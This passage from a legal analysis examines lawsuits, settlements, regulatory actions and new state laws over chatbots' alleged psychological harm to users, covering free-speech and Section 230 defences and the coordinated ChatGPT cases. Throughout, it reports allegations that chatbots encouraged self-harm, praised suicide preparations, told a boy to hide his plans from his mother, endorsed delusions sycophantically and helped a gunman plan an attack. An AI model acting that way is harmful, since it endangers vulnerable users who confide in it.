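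Closing the account shows that OpenAI thought she had broken its rules, but it may not have expected an attack. It is also a much smaller step than sending armed officers to a teenager's home. *Thompson* suggests that even her therapist might have owed the victims no duty under California law unless her messages identified the school or particular people. The plaintiffs may reply that *Thompson* concerned a vague threat to a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI could have reported one known person to police, who could investigate. They also claim that ChatGPT was defective, which would let them recover damages without proving a duty to report, but they need evidence that it encouraged or assisted the attack.

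A duty that applied only when employees had read a threat would give companies a reason not to look. The Florida State widow tries to avoid this problem in her suit by arguing that OpenAI either ignored the signs or failed to build a system that would detect them. If courts accept her argument, companies will have to search far more private conversations for signs of violence and report some people who would never have hurt anyone.

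## Answering the defences of free speech, immunity and user misuse

A family can prove every element of its claim and still lose to a defence. Free speech is the most powerful defence because it could defeat nearly every claim before the family sees any of the company's records. Section 230, a US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, could do the same if it applied. Blaming the user usually only reduces the damages, and a company's terms of service may determine whether a jury hears the case.

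### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment restricts government, but it also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that orders a speaker to pay damages is using the state's power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Character.AI relied on it in January 2025, when it asked the judge to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sets out the company's motion. The argument has three premises:

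1. What a chatbot writes is speech, or at least its users have a right to receive it.
2. Making the company pay would punish the content of that speech.
3. The content falls outside the exceptions to the First Amendment, such as incitement and obscenity.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Goldman thinks the first premise is obvious, because "speech" means stringing words together. The main objection is that speech expresses somebody's ideas, and nobody at Character.AI chose what its chatbots wrote to Garcia's son, Sewell. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, similarly says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025)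 that a chatbot starts with some rough parameters and then "it's on its own".

The digital-rights group EFF replies that developers and users both make expressive choices that affect the output. It also warns that without First Amendment protection for chatbots, the government could ban those that criticise it. That danger is a good reason to protect chatbots from censorship, but not to exempt their makers from all liability for injuries, since newspapers have strong protection from censorship and still lose libel suits.

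A defence based on the right to receive speech avoids the problem of intent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The recipients' rights were enough, whether or not the foreign senders had any. Users might likewise have a right to read what a chatbot writes, even though it has no rights itself. But people had written the propaganda, so the case does not settle whether the right extends to text without a human author.

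It is also awkward to use Sewell's right to read the messages against a suit over what those messages did to him. Goldman, who is generally sympathetic to the defence, is uncomfortable with this too. The company's argument is stronger when it concerns other users, because Garcia also wanted a court order that would have changed how the chatbots worked for everyone.

### What the *Garcia* court decided

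In an order of May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted Character.AI's argument that it could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company also had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". Character.AI had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were similar in the relevant way.

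She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they let a language model determine which posts are hateful. Barrett left the question open, and no other justice joined her opinion, so it gives either side little support.

The judge did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and Character.AI could have raised the defence again later with evidence about how its model works. Advocates on both sides nevertheless described the order as broader than it was. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, listed as a takeaway that the outputs "are not protected speech". The free-speech group FIRE opposed the ruling but read it almost as broadly. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned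 of the consequences of "placing AI output entirely outside the First Amendment". Some reporters made the same mistake, including Maruccia in *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*.

FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in quickly because early rulings on a new medium can become the accepted default for decades. But defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The order therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

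### Whether liability would punish content

Character.AI's second premise is easy to defend when a complaint is about particular messages. If the chatbot had written something kinder, there would be no lawsuit, so the jury would be deciding which words were acceptable. The law professor Eugene Volokh told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* also romanticises teenage suicide, and that juries should not decide whether a portrayal of suicide is unreasonably positive. He added that a tiny fraction of an audience nearly always accounts for the harmful behaviour, and that creators should not have to worry about being liable for it.

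Plaintiffs have a good answer when they complain about the app's design, which the *Garcia* order separated from the ideas expressed in the app. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the complaint would still make sense if the chatbot had written something different. Garcia's complaint about age checks would, but a complaint that ChatGPT praised a young man's preparations for suicide would not.

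Goldman rejects this distinction, arguing that designing an app is itself expression and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Goldman also argued in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court undermined that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their users' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The ruling concerns sexual material that states may already keep from children, so it supports age checks for a chatbot's erotic role-play much more clearly than for its help with homework.

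Judges also disagree about features that hold people's attention. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected addiction claims over the game platform Roblox. The court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying the game was engaging. But in *Meta v. Bonta*, a California ruling from August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law that restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and concluded that they were not the platforms' own speech.

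Plaintiffs could describe sycophancy in the same way, since a sycophantic chatbot reflects the user's beliefs. The comparison is limited, because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes new sentences. The platforms have also appealed.

### Whether an exception applies

Incitement is the exception to First Amendment protection that companies discuss most. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims will probably fail unless the plaintiffs can meet this test. Few could, because suicide is not a crime, the alleged influence often lasts for months, and there is no evidence that an AI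 company wanted its users to die.

Fraud and defamation are exceptions to free speech protection, as incitement is. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech does not stop it from also being a threat or sexual exploitation. Garcia made a broader argument, reported in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), that the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful even if it was speech. That argument is risky because in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to create new exceptions by weighing the value of speech against its harm. Garcia would have done better to argue that particular messages fit an existing exception, which is easier for sexual messages to a 14-year-old than for gloomy ones.

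### Earlier cases of words blamed for injuries

Courts have usually protected people who publish to a general audience. *McCollum v. CBS*, the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music, concerned a 19-year-old listener who had killed himself. The California Court of Appeal held that the songs were not incitement, since they did not command anyone to commit suicide immediately, and that the defendants owed the listener no duty. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a 14-year-old died imitating a dangerous sexual practice after reading about it in an article in the magazine that warned readers not to try it. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court reversed the award because describing something dangerous is not the same as urging people to do it.

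In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide that contained errors and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. Chatbot plaintiffs can cite that remark, but the case was not about software.

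Companies get less protection when they help someone do something specific. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after consulting a manual on contract killing. The victims' relatives sued the manual's publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The publisher, which later settled, had conceded for the purposes of its motion that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI would never make such a concession, and without it the *Rice* plaintiffs would have had a much harder case. Still, the decision shows that detailed practical help can lose protection even when it comes in a book.

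*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) is closer to the chatbot cases because it concerned private conversations with vulnerable people. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people he met to kill themselves. Two of them died. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could not make it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but could punish assisting it, which could include giving instructions. A trial judge then convicted him of assisting one of the deaths.

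This is a serious problem for families who rely on Section 401 of California's Penal Code. If a California court followed Minnesota's reasoning, only the section's ban on aiding suicide would remain. The families can point out that Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence, but her words were unusually direct.

California also has a precedent that favours plaintiffs. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The state supreme court upheld a verdict against the station, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* because the station urged its listeners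 on in real time, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier.

A chatbot is more like the radio station in this respect. It replies within seconds to one person, who may have just said that he is suicidal. Volokh argues that chatbots should largely have the same protection as controversial music, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*. The comparison works for a chatbot that writes a bleak poem, but not for one replying to a user who says he is about to die, because a song cannot respond to its listener.

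The free speech defence is therefore strongest against a claim like the Habib family's, that ChatGPT persuaded their son of a dark philosophy. It is weaker where a chatbot allegedly gave practical help, and weakest where the complaint is about a missing safeguard. A company that wins on free speech may have some allegations dismissed and still have to go to trial on the rest.

The next ruling may come from the Florida State University case. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, and the judge does not appear to have ruled yet. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, so *Rice* is a better precedent for her than the suicide cases are, though she would still have to address intent.

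### Why Section 230 fits chatbots poorly

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a reader posts a libel in the comment section of a newspaper's website, the victim can sue the reader but not the newspaper. The law does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's replies, so OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for creating them.

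The contrary argument is that a model only rearranges the text it learned from, which other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. Courts have let search engines keep their immunity when they display excerpts from websites, and a chatbot that repeats a web page almost word for word does much the same thing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot merely elaborated on a delusion the user already had. Character.AI could add that its users write many of the characters.

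This argument is reasonable for quotations but weak for most of the messages in dispute. When a chatbot generates a message telling a particular boy to hide his plans from his mother, that sentence comes from neither a website nor the boy, and his family is suing over what the chatbot itself contributed.

A ruling about advertising supports this view. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a federal court in California held in March 2026 that Section 230 might not protect Meta from claims over advertisements that its own AI tools helped produce. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think social media companies could lose their immunity for such advertisements if other courts agree. Their firm, Katten, cautions in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the court was only deciding whether the case could proceed and that its ruling does not bind other judges.

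Section 230 immunity is also hard to reconcile with the free-speech defence, because a company claiming both has to say that the words it defends as its own speech came from somebody else. Crowell & Moring warns that a company whose AI generates new content might lose both protections. Defendants may raise inconsistent defences, and they can reduce the conflict by relying on users' right to receive speech. Goldman suspects that Character.AI emphasised its users' rights so that it could avoid saying whether it was the publisher.

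Chatbot companies have made little use of Section 230 so far. Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 that nobody had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. OpenAI listed it as a defence in its November answer to the Raines' complaint, but defendants routinely list every defence they might want later. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, found that many early suits over conversational AI did not depend on the statute. No court appears to have dismissed a chatbot-injury suit because of it.

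Even if the statute did cover a chatbot's words, it might not cover the app's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let them sue because their complaint was about how Snap had designed the app, not about anything a user had posted. Crowell & Moring reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court took a similar view of Meta's algorithms and engagement features.

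### Disclaimers and limits on liability

Companies also rely on what they told users beforehand. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, and such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled against a man who said ChatGPT had defamed him. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that, given the warnings, no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact. Such a win is not guaranteed, even in defamation cases. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

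A warning about accuracy is an even weaker defence against a claim of psychological harm. The court in *Walters* asked how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, but a delusional user does not read reasonably, and the company may know that some of its users are delusional. The warning also covers only factual errors, and a lonely teenager who knows that a chatbot gets dates wrong may still follow its advice about his family.

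Terms of service often also limit how much the company has to pay. A mother who testified to the Senate under the name Jane Doe said that Character.AI's terms capped its liability at $100 (Doe (2025)). California courts are unlikely to enforce such a cap in a serious injury case. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the state supreme court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to escape strict liability for injuries. State law also prevents companies from excusing themselves in advance from liability for fraud or deliberate harm. Courts are more likely to enforce a cap when an adult claims ordinary negligence or disputes a subscription fee.

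### Blaming the user

OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT must meet a demanding test. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. It is not extraordinary for teenagers to ignore terms of service, and OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards suggests it expected some users to try.

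Comparative fault is a more realistic defence. The jury assigns a percentage of the blame to everyone at fault, and the damages fall accordingly. If a jury valued a family's losses at $10 million and found the user 30% responsible, the family would receive $7 million. California applies this rule to strict liability as well as negligence, and it lets plaintiffs recover something even if they were mostly to blame. Under a 2023 Florida law, a plaintiff who was more than half at fault generally recovers nothing.

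A jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult. The company could also try to partly blame his family, since its answer to the complaint refers to people who failed to respond to his distress. That argument is legally legitimate, but a jury may resent it coming from a company that knew more about his plans than his parents did.

It is unclear whether a suicidal user can be at fault for the suicide. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's supreme court refused to let a hospital blame a patient for harming herself when its staff had a duty to prevent that harm. Otherwise the hospital could have used the patient's illness as an excuse for not treating it. This reasoning would help chatbot plaintiffs only if a court first decided that the company had a duty to protect suicidal users. Without such a duty, a jury could reduce the damages for an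 adult who deliberately tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous information.

### Arbitration clauses and children

Many terms of service require users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. It can be quicker than a trial, but it usually keeps the evidence out of public view and leaves little room for appeal. Doe testified that Character.AI forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted when he was 15. She said the company made clear that they would be "stuck in appeals for years" if they refused.

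Children can cancel most contracts they make, but a family may still have to go to arbitration to argue that an arbitration clause does not bind their child. This is because many contracts also contain a delegation clause, which leaves disputes about the arbitration agreement to the arbitrator. In MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), parents suing the company call this a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy.

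Character.AI's arbitration clause did not keep every child out of court. An arbitrator found that the clause did not cover one minor's claims, and a federal magistrate judge in Texas then let the child's lawsuit resume, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The parents had been contesting the clause since at least March 2025, and the judge lifted the stay in October, so the clause delayed the lawsuit by months even though it did not apply.

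Roblox has had more success. National Law Review describes a case in which a court sent a family to arbitration after considering both the child's right to cancel and the delegation clause. A ten-year-old can accept such an agreement by pressing a button, without a parent knowing. An order from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) describes a screen on which anyone redeeming a Roblox gift card declared that they, and a parent if they were under 18, accepted the arbitration clause.

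Adults have fewer ways to escape a chatbot's terms, because they cannot cancel a contract on grounds of age. If a user dies, the relatives may be in a better position, because in California a wrongful-death claim belongs to the surviving family, who usually never accepted the terms. The dead user's own claims pass to the estate and may remain subject to those terms. Emma's lawyers say she never went looking for a chatbot, so Google would first have to show that she or her parents had agreed to any terms.

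## How the lawsuits and official investigations have been resolved so far

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot psychologically harmed anyone. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general published by an app company, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. The survey left out state court dockets, where most of the ChatGPT suits are. But on 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the San Francisco families as still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

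So far the cases have mostly produced settlements and procedural orders, such as orders assigning a case to a particular judge. Neither establishes whether a company wronged someone.

### The Character.AI settlement

On 7 January 2026, Megan Garcia, Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google told the Florida court that they had agreed to settle "in principle" after mediation. The defendants also settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. Courts generally have to approve a settlement of a child's claim, and finishing the deal took nine months. According to Moen, a filing in the New York case describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Garcia dropped her suit on 15 October, and the Texas suit ended on 21 October. Both dismissals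 were "with prejudice", which bars the families from suing again on the same claims.

The phrase "numerous claimants" suggests that the deal also covers people who never sued. In November 2025, Garcia's lawyers said they represented several more families with unfiled claims against Character.AI.

The public does not know how much the families received, who paid it, whether anyone admitted fault, or whether Character.AI promised to change its app. Who paid matters because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, the day after the referee's approval. The lawsuits may not be the main reason it failed. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that the company also had significant trouble earning revenue.

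The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, so an injured user who has not settled will probably have to join the other creditors and may recover only part of what a jury would have awarded. States can usually continue suits that enforce consumer-protection laws, though they may struggle to collect penalties. Google is not bankrupt, but it argued in Garcia's case that it was only an investor and service provider and had not made the app. The judge let the claims against Google proceed without deciding whether that was true, and the settlement did not resolve the question.

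The settlement sets no precedent because it is a contract that binds only the people who signed it. It is also weak evidence that Character.AI caused any of the deaths. A company may pay a family to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or the exposure of its internal messages, even if it expects to win.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked California's courts to assign their suits against OpenAI, and the Raines' suit, to one judge. They argued that all eight cases concerned the same product, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would raise the same defences in each. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If the suits stayed separate, the same employees might have to testify repeatedly, and different judges might disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product.

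The lawyers relied on *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a California appeals court favoured coordinating about 600 breast implant suits even though the implants had different makers and designs. The products in the ChatGPT suits are more alike, but the injuries range from delusions to suicide to the killing of another person. It therefore makes sense to share evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, though evidence about what caused each injury will overlap much less.

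OpenAI supported the request. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Edelson PC filed both objectors' suits, according to the law firm's own account of its cases (Edelson PC, 2026). Judge Stephen Murphy did not record the objectors' reasons, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the other seven plaintiffs and had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and immediately paused every case until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and the order made that request unnecessary.

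News reports disagree about how many cases Murphy coordinated. The best authority for the starting number is the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which lists 12 cases, the original eight and four added later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave 13 after the hearing. The extra case was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which appeared on a spreadsheet that the lawyers emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no information that they had given proper notice of it. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) refers to an "initial batch" of 10, which the Judicial Council, the body that oversees California's courts, had approved by March.

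The total has since almost tripled to 33, by Focal News's count. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that there were about two dozen suits and could soon be 50 or more. Besides the Habibs, plaintiffs from abroad include a Canadian mother who sued in a California state court in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

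Judge Ethan Schulman can decide the legal questions shared by the coordinated cases, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and whether free speech protections cover its replies. He can also decide which records OpenAI must hand over and which experts may testify. If he ruled that ChatGPT was a service, he could remove the strict liability claims from all 33 suits at once, though the families would keep their negligence claims. The losing side could ask the state's First District Court of Appeal to review his decision, and a published opinion from that court would bind trial judges throughout California.

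Coordinated cases can be tried separately. Judges in large proceedings often try a few representative cases first, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

Schulman began planning the litigation, which Swift expects could last for years, at a hearing on 24 July. In early August he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the families' claims are legally sound.

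California's coordinated suits over social media took about three years to reach a first trial, which ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. One of the four lead lawyers in the ChatGPT cases helped lead that trial, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The ChatGPT cases could move faster because lawyers can reuse some of the same arguments, but a verdict in 2027 would be quick compared with the social media suits.

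### The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death

OpenAI also faces suits that Schulman does not control. After Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, her estate sued OpenAI in state court. His estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT also contributed to his suicide.

OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's case because the state court was already dealing with the same events. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision about Colorado water rights, federal courts may give way to a state court only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, citing "substantial doubt" that the state cases would settle everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

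Seeborg's main reason was that the two estates complain of different harms. The difference matters to the failure-to-warn claims because OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could endanger suicidal users without knowing that it could endanger their relatives. Seeborg also found that duplicate lawsuits are common and that duplication is no reason to stop a case. He wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer to the state court.

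This was a procedural win for Soelberg's estate. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or contributed to the suicide. Because of his ruling, a federal judge and a state judge may both have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. Neither has to follow the other, so OpenAI could win on that question in one court and lose in the other.

### The suits over Gemini

The two main suits over Gemini are both at an early stage in federal court in California. The judge in the Gavalas case had probably not ruled on Google's request to dismiss it by late October, since Moen surveyed federal dockets and found only one substantive ruling in any chatbot-injury case, the order in Garcia's case. If the judge grants Google's request, the ruling could establish early that a general assistant's replies fall outside product law. Otherwise, Gavalas's father can start demanding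 Google's internal records.

The suit by Emma's parents reached federal court only on 4 November, according to Law360. Google joined the settlement of claims over Character.AI's chatbots and may have paid part of it, but it is not known to have settled any claim over its own chatbots.

### What public officials have done

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI. It asked how they tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limited children's use, and what they told parents about the risks. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings or sued a company as a result. That is not surprising after 15 months, since the FTC's study of social media and video companies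 under the same power began in December 2020 and its report came out in September 2024.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting, and within two weeks he announced a criminal investigation. Florida does not appear to have charged the company with a crime, but in June it filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. To win against Altman personally, the state would normally have to prove that he took part in or approved the conduct at issue, not just that he ran the company.

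Eight more states sued in October, so judges in nine states may now consider many of the same claims. The nine suits have no equivalent of Judge Schulman, and each judge will apply a different state's consumer law. Moen found no rulings in any of the cases by 25 October. The suits also go well beyond psychological harm. Bernard and Hendrix report that Montana is suing under its privacy law and that Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state could therefore win a large settlement over children's data without proving anything about delusions or suicide.

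Kentucky and Pennsylvania are suing Character.AI. Its bankruptcy should not stop them from seeking a court order against the company, but they may collect little money.

One regulator outside the United States, Italy's data protection authority, has finished a case against a companion chatbot, Replika. In February 2023, it ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million. The fine was for privacy violations and a lack of age checks, so it is not a finding that Replika made anyone ill. The authority acted within weeks of taking up the case in 2023 because it did not have to prove that the app had injured a particular person.

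### What each kind of action can achieve

A family that wants an explanation may be badly served by the settlement that pays it soonest. The main routes offer different things:

| Route | Money | Internal documents | Changes to the chatbot | Public finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private settlement | Goes to the family, often in secret | Usually stay secret | Only if the company agrees | None |
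| Private trial | Damages for the family | Trial exhibits usually become public | Possible, if the family asks for an order | A verdict about one person |
| State lawsuit | Penalties, mostly for the state | The complaint may quote them | An order can protect every user in the state | A judgment, unless the case settles |
| FTC study | None | The agency sees them first | None directly | A report on the industry |

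Only the private settlements have clearly produced money in the United States, and the amounts are secret.

Lawsuits have made some evidence public without a trial. In October 2026, a newly unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint revealed conversations from 2025 in which Character.AI's chatbots allegedly encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026), but Character.AI had added safeguards after those conversations. Kentucky's lawyers also chose which conversations to quote.

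Complaints also make claims about companies' internal decisions. In an April 2026 suit, a woman says ChatGPT helped her former partner harass her. She alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. If discovery confirms this, it will be much stronger evidence of what the company knew than a chat log would be.

In January 2026, a federal judge in an unrelated copyright case ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to Edelson PC. The sample may be the best data for estimating how often ChatGPT endorses delusions, provided OpenAI chose the conversations at random. But courts normally restrict such records to the case in which a party obtained them, so families suing over a death cannot simply use them. They can still cite the order as an example of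 a court making OpenAI hand over conversations on a very large scale.

No American court is known to have ordered a company to redesign a chatbot because of psychological harm. Soelberg's estate is asking for additional safety measures as well as damages, and states can seek similar orders. So far, companies have made changes under pressure but without an order. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors before it settled. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Altman apologised and OpenAI changed its rules on when to contact the police. These changes reached users years before a verdict could have. But a company can reverse a voluntary change whenever it likes, as OpenAI reportedly did when customers objected to a less flattering ChatGPT. If it defied a court order, it would risk being held in contempt.

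## Writing rules for chatbots that talk to vulnerable people

Legislatures can do what no American court is known to have done and order companies to change how their chatbots treat vulnerable users. They can also act on weaker evidence than a court needs, because a safety rule only has to reduce a risk, and nobody has to prove that a chatbot injured a particular person. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026 and found that the laws had the same basic structure. California and New York have since passed second, much stricter laws:

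| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Main duties | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | All users | Refer suicidal users to crisis services; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Keep a suicide protocol; disclose that the chatbot is AI | Injured people |
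| New York's law on minors | January 2027 | Under-18s | Avoid 12 "unsafe" features | Attorney general |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Under-18s | Assess risks, limit time, respond to crises, prevent 14 behaviours, undergo audits | Injured children and public prosecutors |

### Which chatbots and which users to cover

A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss several of the best-known cases. Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini for help with his writing, and Adam Raine used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) therefore covers any chatbot, however it is marketed, that gives humanlike replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", unless it serves only a purpose such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT and Gemini probably qualify, because people already confide in them.

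New York's first law is narrower. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines a companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and Google could argue that this describes Gemini.

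New York's second law closes that gap. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts research and customer-service tools only if they cannot talk about anything else. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, objected that an earlier draft would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The draft would have covered them, but those are the tools that Adam Raine and Emma were using. Companies have good reason to contest definitions, since an exemption removes every duty. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to have state rules written to exempt some of their key products.

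Most of the new duties protect only children, which fits the evidence on delusions poorly because most of the people in Morrin and colleagues' accounts were adults. None of the four laws mentions delusions or mania. An adult in a delusional spiral is entitled to little more than a notice that the chatbot is AI and, if he mentions suicide, a crisis number. Lawmakers have understandable reasons for starting with children, since courts give states more freedom to restrict what children see than what adults see, and few politicians vote against child safety bills. Adam's Law passed California's Senate 39 to 0 and its Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office.

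### Finding out who is a child

SB 243 gave children extra protection only if the operator "knows" they are minors, so a company could avoid those duties by not finding out. The two newer laws remove that incentive. Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires an operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the version meant for children. New York requires an age check before an operator can offer anyone the features it prohibits for minors.

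The main objection to age checks is that a company cannot identify the children without also checking the adults. An identity document is especially sensitive when a company could link it to a record of someone's suicidal thoughts. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks.

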